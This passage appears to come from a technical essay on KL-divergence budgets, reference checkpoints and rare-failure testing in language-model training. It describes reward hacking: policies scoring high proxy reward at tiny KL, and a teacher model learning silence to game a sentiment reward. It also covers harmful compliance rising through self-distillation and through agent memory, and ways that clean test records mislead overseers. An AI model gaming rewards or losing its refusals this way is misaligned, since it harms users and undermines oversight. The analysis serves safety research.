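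KL estimates are noisiest, relative to the divergence itself, when the divergence is small. In one round of the Gaussian example, the log-ratio averages 0.02 nats with a standard deviation of 0.2, so 46% of samples are negative. Estimating that round's KL with a standard error of 10% would take 10,000 samples. Over all rounds, the log-ratio averages 50 nats with a standard deviation of 10, so four samples give the same relative accuracy. Measuring the total directly therefore takes fewer samples here than measuring its parts, and it is also more informative.

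Many training libraries add π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 to each sampled log-ratio. This prevents negative values and leaves the average correct, but Amini and colleagues show that the variance can be unbounded, because the added ratio is enormous for responses that π rarely gives and π₀ often gives. Their alternative also samples a response, but it calculates the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every position and adds up the results. The models already compute those distributions, so they don't need to be run again, and the variance is never higher than that of the simple average. In tests with GPT-2, this method also made training more stable.

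Any estimator can miss a large change in the probability of a rare answer. Suppose training raises the probability of a dangerous answer from one in a billion to one in 10,000. This 100,000-fold increase adds only about 0.001 nats to the KL, and a sample of ordinary size would probably miss it. If developers already have examples of dangerous answers, they can calculate π(y)/π₀(y) for each one without waiting for the model to produce it. That would reveal an increase in the probability of those answers, but not of others.

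### Length, prompts and direction

The KL of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 0.2 nats for a 20-token answer and 20 nats for a 2,000-token one, so per-token KL is a poor guide to the total unless the response length is also reported. A model that learns to write longer answers can reach a limit on total KL while its per-token KL stays constant.

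The measured KL also depends on the prompts. An average of 5 nats over 1,000 prompts could come from 5,000 nats on one prompt and none on the rest. KL measured on ordinary questions may reveal nothing about divergence on requests for dangerous information. In *Selective Generalization*, Clarke, Cocola and colleagues compared seven ways of keeping narrow training from causing misaligned behaviour elsewhere. A simple KL penalty on a small set of alignment data worked better than more sophisticated methods, while just adding those data to the training set was not enough.

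Studies of forgetting also measure the distance from the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The KL from the starting model, measured only on the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty moved the model less than supervised fine-tuning and caused less forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL and the loss of performance on other tasks across several models, methods and datasets. This corresponds to about 27% of the variation. The KL estimates used only 100 examples, so noise may explain part of the difference.

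Both papers use KL(π₀ ‖ π), the reverse of the training penalty, which averages over the original model's responses and so detects lost behaviour much better than new behaviour. Suppose π₀ gives a certain answer one time in a million, and π gives it 41% of the time but otherwise copies π₀. Then KL(π ‖ π₀) is 5 nats, but KL(π₀ ‖ π) is only 0.53, and would still be 0.53 if π₀ gave that answer one time in a trillion. A low value in these studies is therefore good evidence that a model has kept its old skills, but weak evidence that it has not acquired a harmful new behaviour.

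### High rewards at almost no divergence

Even an accurately measured KL budget can fail if the reward has extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The proxy is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that when the proxy is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL. If the extreme values come from the error and true utility is light-tailed, those policies are no more useful than the base policy in the limit.

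The construction raises the total probability of all responses with a reward above a threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. If c is 10 and the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³ under the base policy, the divergence from the base policy falls as t rises.

| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats |
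| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats |

With an exponential tail, where the probability of a reward above t is e^(−t), the same construction would require a divergence of close to 10 nats at any high threshold. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the optimal policy's true utility as high as desired.

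They tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, although one result was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under a Llama chat model. Using it in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, too little to make this particular exploit worthwhile.

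The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to make both reward and KL large. Limiting rewards to a fixed range prevents the unlimited version of the problem, but they warn that clipping can itself distort a reward. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. They also doubt that error and utility are independent in practice, and suggest that dependence between them may explain overoptimization with light-tailed reward models. So neither the positive theorem nor a light-tailed reward guarantees that a KL budget is safe.

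### A cheap switch to simple behaviour

Cohen and colleagues question whether the base policy is trustworthy enough to be the reference for a KL budget. A language model only imitates the people who wrote its training data. Suppose those people never take some action, but the model gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the people to the model is only about 0.01 nats, so the model is a good imitation. But a policy that copies the model has zero KL from the model and infinite KL from the people, because it sometimes takes an action that they never take.

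Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable explanation of human behaviour and more weight to simpler ones. One such explanation is that people behave normally until some new event occurs and then pursue a different plan. No earlier data can contradict it, because the event has never happened. If describing the event and the plan adds 20 bits to the explanation, the imitator must give the switch a relative weight of at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A policy that makes the switch therefore adds at most about 14 nats to its total KL divergence from the imitator, however long it then follows the plan.

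That plan can nearly maximize the reward. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows extremely slowly.

The team tested part of this argument with Mixtral, a model trained only to predict text. The trained policy played a teacher in a 256-token conversation and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, since silence was easy to predict once the pattern was established. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently but still used nearly all its budget on this strategy.

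GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat policy's in 89%. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had empty replies at least as often, despite lower KL per token. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total KL instead of KL per token.

The experiment shows that a budget of 10 or 20 nats, measured from the original model over the whole conversation, can be enough for a lasting change of behaviour. It does not confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

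A density-ratio limit would restrict this switch much more tightly. If the base model goes silent in one conversation in a million, a limit of e⁵ on the ratio for whole conversations keeps silence below 0.015% of conversations. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy instead. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation assigns to it, and uses the leftover probability to request help from a person. If the true explanation is among them, any policy within B nats of this imitator is also within B nats of the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

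## Whether a newer checkpoint can be trusted as the reference

Developers who refresh the reference without retesting it rely on an argument by induction:

1. The original checkpoint is acceptable.
2. Each round produces a policy close to its reference.
3. Any policy close to an acceptable policy is acceptable.
4. Therefore every later policy is acceptable.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and developers can support the first two with tests and per-round limits. The problem is the premise that a policy close to an acceptable one is also acceptable.

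Suppose a policy is acceptable if at most 100 in a million of its answers are dangerous, and is close to the previous policy if it no more than doubles the probability of any response. The original checkpoint gives 1 dangerous answer in a million. If every round doubles that rate, it reaches 64 in a million after six rounds and 128 after seven. The seventh policy is then unacceptable, even though it is close to the sixth, which is acceptable.

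The argument that a policy close to an acceptable one must also be acceptable has the same structure as the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing all of them does. That puzzle depends on the vagueness of "heap", but here the standard is an exact number, and the premise still fails at whichever round first misses that standard. Small enough steps can also lead from almost any language model policy to almost any other. If closeness always preserved acceptability, a single acceptable policy would therefore make even a policy that gives almost nothing but dangerous answers acceptable.

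The argument works if we track the margin between the checkpoint and the limit. The checkpoint starts a factor of 100 below the limit, and by the quantilizer product bound, each round can shrink that margin by up to a factor of 2, so the margin is enough for six rounds.

The safety margin would not shrink if something in each round pushed the rate of unsafe answers back down. One might hope that a safe model would do this for its successors by supplying safe answers as training data.

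### Safety lost over many small updates

Newer checkpoints could not be trusted in experiments by Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. Self-distillation trains a model to make the same predictions without some extra text as it makes with that text in its prompt. The extra text here was a short cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". After every update, the new model became the teacher for the next one. The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models refused or answered safely.

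With the cue "Excellent", compliance with 440 other harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. In a variant that trained on answers written without the cue, compliance rose to about half. Replacing the cue with feedback from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals still raised Qwen3's compliance to as much as 64%. Performance on mathematics and instruction following held up, so a developer who tested only those abilities would not have noticed the rise in compliance.

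These are peak figures, because the team picked the training epoch with the highest harm scores on validation questions, after excluding models that had begun to produce nonsense. Harmless prompts had this effect when the team selected them for the purpose, but not when they were chosen at random. The team suspects that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that repetition amplifies the change. The experiment shows that safety can erode through small updates from a moving teacher. It used distillation rather than preference training, so it does not show that a refreshed DPO reference has the same effect.

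In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied models that invented coding tasks and learned by solving them. The researchers measured responses to harmful requests every 10 steps and found that safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Those runs started from base models, which had not had the usual training to refuse such requests.

Their other result involves no training. A coding agent wrote down strategies from past tasks and read them before new ones. After three rounds, its refusal rate on requests for harmful code had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%. The weights never changed, so the KL divergence between checkpoints would have been zero. The relevant policy for an agent with a memory therefore includes the memory as well as the weights.

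Such declines are not inevitable. When Roe and colleagues repeatedly trained models on documents that earlier models had written, a planted trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs, though continual DPO amplified traits much more reliably.

### Ways to repair the argument

A developer can fix the number of rounds in advance and accept the weaker bound on their combined effect. In the example, six rounds give a bound of 64 in a million. This only works if the developer keeps to that number, because adding another round whenever the results look good leaves no limit on the total. The approach suits a project with an end date better than an assistant that gets a monthly update. At a factor of 2 per month, the assistant's bound reaches 0.4% after a year.

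If training keeps penalizing divergence from the original checkpoint, trust in a newer checkpoint doesn't have to be established by induction from one checkpoint to the next. A penalty strong enough to enforce a total limit keeps every policy close to the original, not just to its predecessor, so the margin has to cover only one comparison, however long training lasts. The developer still has to choose a limit that controls rare events, and an ordinary KL budget controls them poorly.

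The remaining option is to test each new checkpoint and start a fresh bound from it. If tests support a rate of one in a million for the new reference, the margin returns to a factor of 100, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Training can then continue indefinitely without being constrained to stay near the original reference, but the argument depends on the tests.

### How many clean tests a checkpoint needs

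Suppose a developer samples n independent responses and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, holds because −log 0.05 is almost exactly 3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember the rule when they read about operations with no complications so far.

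Supporting a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million samples without a failure, and every new checkpoint needs its own three million. The same arithmetic in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives three billion runs for a rate of one in a billion. Tests on this scale are possible where a program can check the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports evaluations with a million samples on templates for grade-school mathematics problems. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate was 5.3 in a million, higher than 3/n because the confidence level was above 95%.

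Good models will often fail this test. A model that fails once in ten million responses, a tenth of the rate the standard allows, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in three million samples. One failure raises the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million, and the developer must then collect more samples or accept a smaller margin.

The 5% error rate also applies separately to each round. If ten successive checkpoints were all slightly worse than one in a million, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%. Keeping the total risk of a wrong pass below 5% over ten rounds requires about 5.3 million samples per round.

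*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's internal activations to identify partly written responses that seem to be heading for a rare failure, and periodically shifts sampling towards them. This gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, but it works only for a failure that someone has defined beforehand.

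The three million samples are needed to restore the whole margin, but 30,000 are enough to show that a checkpoint meets the standard of 100 in a million. A developer who tests every checkpoint against that standard before using it needs the inductive argument only for failures the tests can't detect.

### What a clean record leaves out

A test covers only the harms its judge can recognize, while a quantilizer's bound also covers the ones it can't. Suppose an assistant sometimes recommends a supplement that damages the liver years later, and no judge knows this. The original checkpoint recommends it once in a million answers, and each round doubles the rate, so after ten rounds it is about 1 in 1,000. Passing a test every round doesn't lower this rate, so the only valid bound on this harm is still the one inherited from the original checkpoint.

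Judges also miss failures they could in principle recognize. If a judge catches half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean samples is 6/n instead of 3/n. If the share it catches is unknown, a clean record gives no upper limit.

The choice of prompts can skew results as much as the choice of judge. Suppose a model complies with one dangerous request in 1,000. If dangerous requests make up one in 10,000 test prompts, three million tests have a 74% chance of finding no failures, which would seem to rule out a failure rate above one in a million. But if they make up one in 100 prompts from real users, the model fails once in 100,000 conversations, ten times that rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reduces this problem by using about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. However, these came only from users who allowed the use of their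 data, and the study excluded conversations with attached files. Even if the model had no failures in all 1.3 million, that could rule out only rates above 2.3 in a million.

An agent's failure at each step of a dangerous task in testing can be weak evidence that it won't complete the task over many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. At 97.5% confidence, these results keep the chance of completing the task below 1% for 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was in the test, which the test can't check.

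Choosing a checkpoint by its test results can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose a run saves 20 checkpoints that each fail slightly more often than once per million prompts, and the developer tests each on three million prompts. There is a 64% chance that at least one gets a clean record. If that one becomes the next reference, its record reflects luck rather than safety. The remedy is to choose a checkpoint using one set of prompts and test it on another set that played no part in the choice or the training.

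Developers may also keep testing until the results look good enough. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, limit the probability that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, and their limit stays valid however often the developer checks the results. They focus on new kinds of failure because they assume developers can fix or plan for the ones they know.

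The method works like a series of bets against the claim that this probability is at least u. In the simplest version, the bettor's money is multiplied by 1 + u after each session with no new kind of failure, and by u after each session with one. If the claim is true, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum. If no new kind of failure appears, the money reaches that point after about 3/u sessions, as in the rule of three. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, so an early failure doesn't ruin the calculation. The team also extends it to imperfect automatic judges and to test prompts that differ from real use in a known way.

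The guarantee applies to one fixed system. If the developer trains the model further to fix a failure, the result is a new system, and the count has to start again.

### The case for a later anchor

But the original checkpoint may not be worth staying near. A model trained only to imitate good answers may also follow harmful instructions, and developers use safety training to move it away from that behaviour. Three rounds of Magnetic Preference Optimization with a refreshed reference made a model's answers much safer, as scored by a separate cost model. A strong pull towards an unsafe original would have prevented some of that improvement.

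A limit on density ratios also restricts good behaviour. If the checkpoint solves a type of problem once in a million attempts, a total factor of 64 keeps the trained model's success rate below 1 in 15,000. Such a limit prevents the model from learning anything it could hardly do before. And if the checkpoint rarely caused harm only because it lacked the skill to finish the task, its low rate of harm is a poor guide to how often a model with that skill would cause harm.

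Some projects train a model in repeated rounds to make it safer. *SIGMA* (2026) starts from a written statement of how the model should behave. The model uses this statement to generate safety training, then acts as the reward model for its own answers. The paper reports that the improvement extends to situations unlike those in training. The document stays fixed here instead of a policy, though the model that interprets it keeps changing.

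*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) alternates between KTO and DPO, using a judge's safety labels. When a preference pair needs a second response, the base model generates it by default, which limits drift between iterations, according to the paper. A fixed model can therefore be useful even when the goal is to change the model being trained.

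### Better and better-evidenced

A later checkpoint may well be the better policy, but whether it is a better anchor depends on how much people know about it, because a bound on the trained policy's failure rate is only as useful as the known failure rate of its anchor. For example, one policy might fail once in a billion responses but have passed only 3,000 tests, while a worse policy fails once in ten million but has passed three million tests. The tests support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the first policy's failure rate and one in a million on the second's, so the worse policy is the better anchor.

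Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how reliable an assessor can claim a new system is when it is probably better than the old one. For example, if the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, their method gives the highest expected failure rate consistent with those two beliefs.

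| Clean tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% |

Without tests, nearly all of the 11% comes from the 10% doubt about the new system, because the assessor's beliefs allow a worse system to fail every time. A thousand tests without a failure almost eliminate that part. But without further assumptions, no number of tests brings the figure below 0.1%, because that is the best the assessor has claimed for the old system.

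Doubt accumulates if the reference is replaced repeatedly without testing. If we are 90% confident that each of five new models is no worse than the one before it, our confidence that this holds for all five could be as low as 50%.

Sometimes the newer checkpoint has been tested more than the original. A supervised fine-tuned model is often an intermediate product that no user ever sees, while the model trained from it may have answered a billion prompts under monitoring. In that case, there is stronger evidence that the released model avoids failures users or monitors would notice, and it is reasonable to make it the new reference.

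The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for the most advanced AI models, follows a similar principle. It lets a developer skip some assessments of a model that is similarly safe to a "safe reference model", or safer. (Here the reference is a model for comparison, not one in a training loss.) The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment itself or have been on the market before the code's publication. A new model that skipped parts of the assessment on this basis would therefore not seem to qualify as a reference for the next one. Developers may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk, but because each comparison goes back to a qualifying model, these increases can't build up unnoticed along a chain of exemptions. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another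 for each model that relied on it, or to complete the assessments those models skipped.
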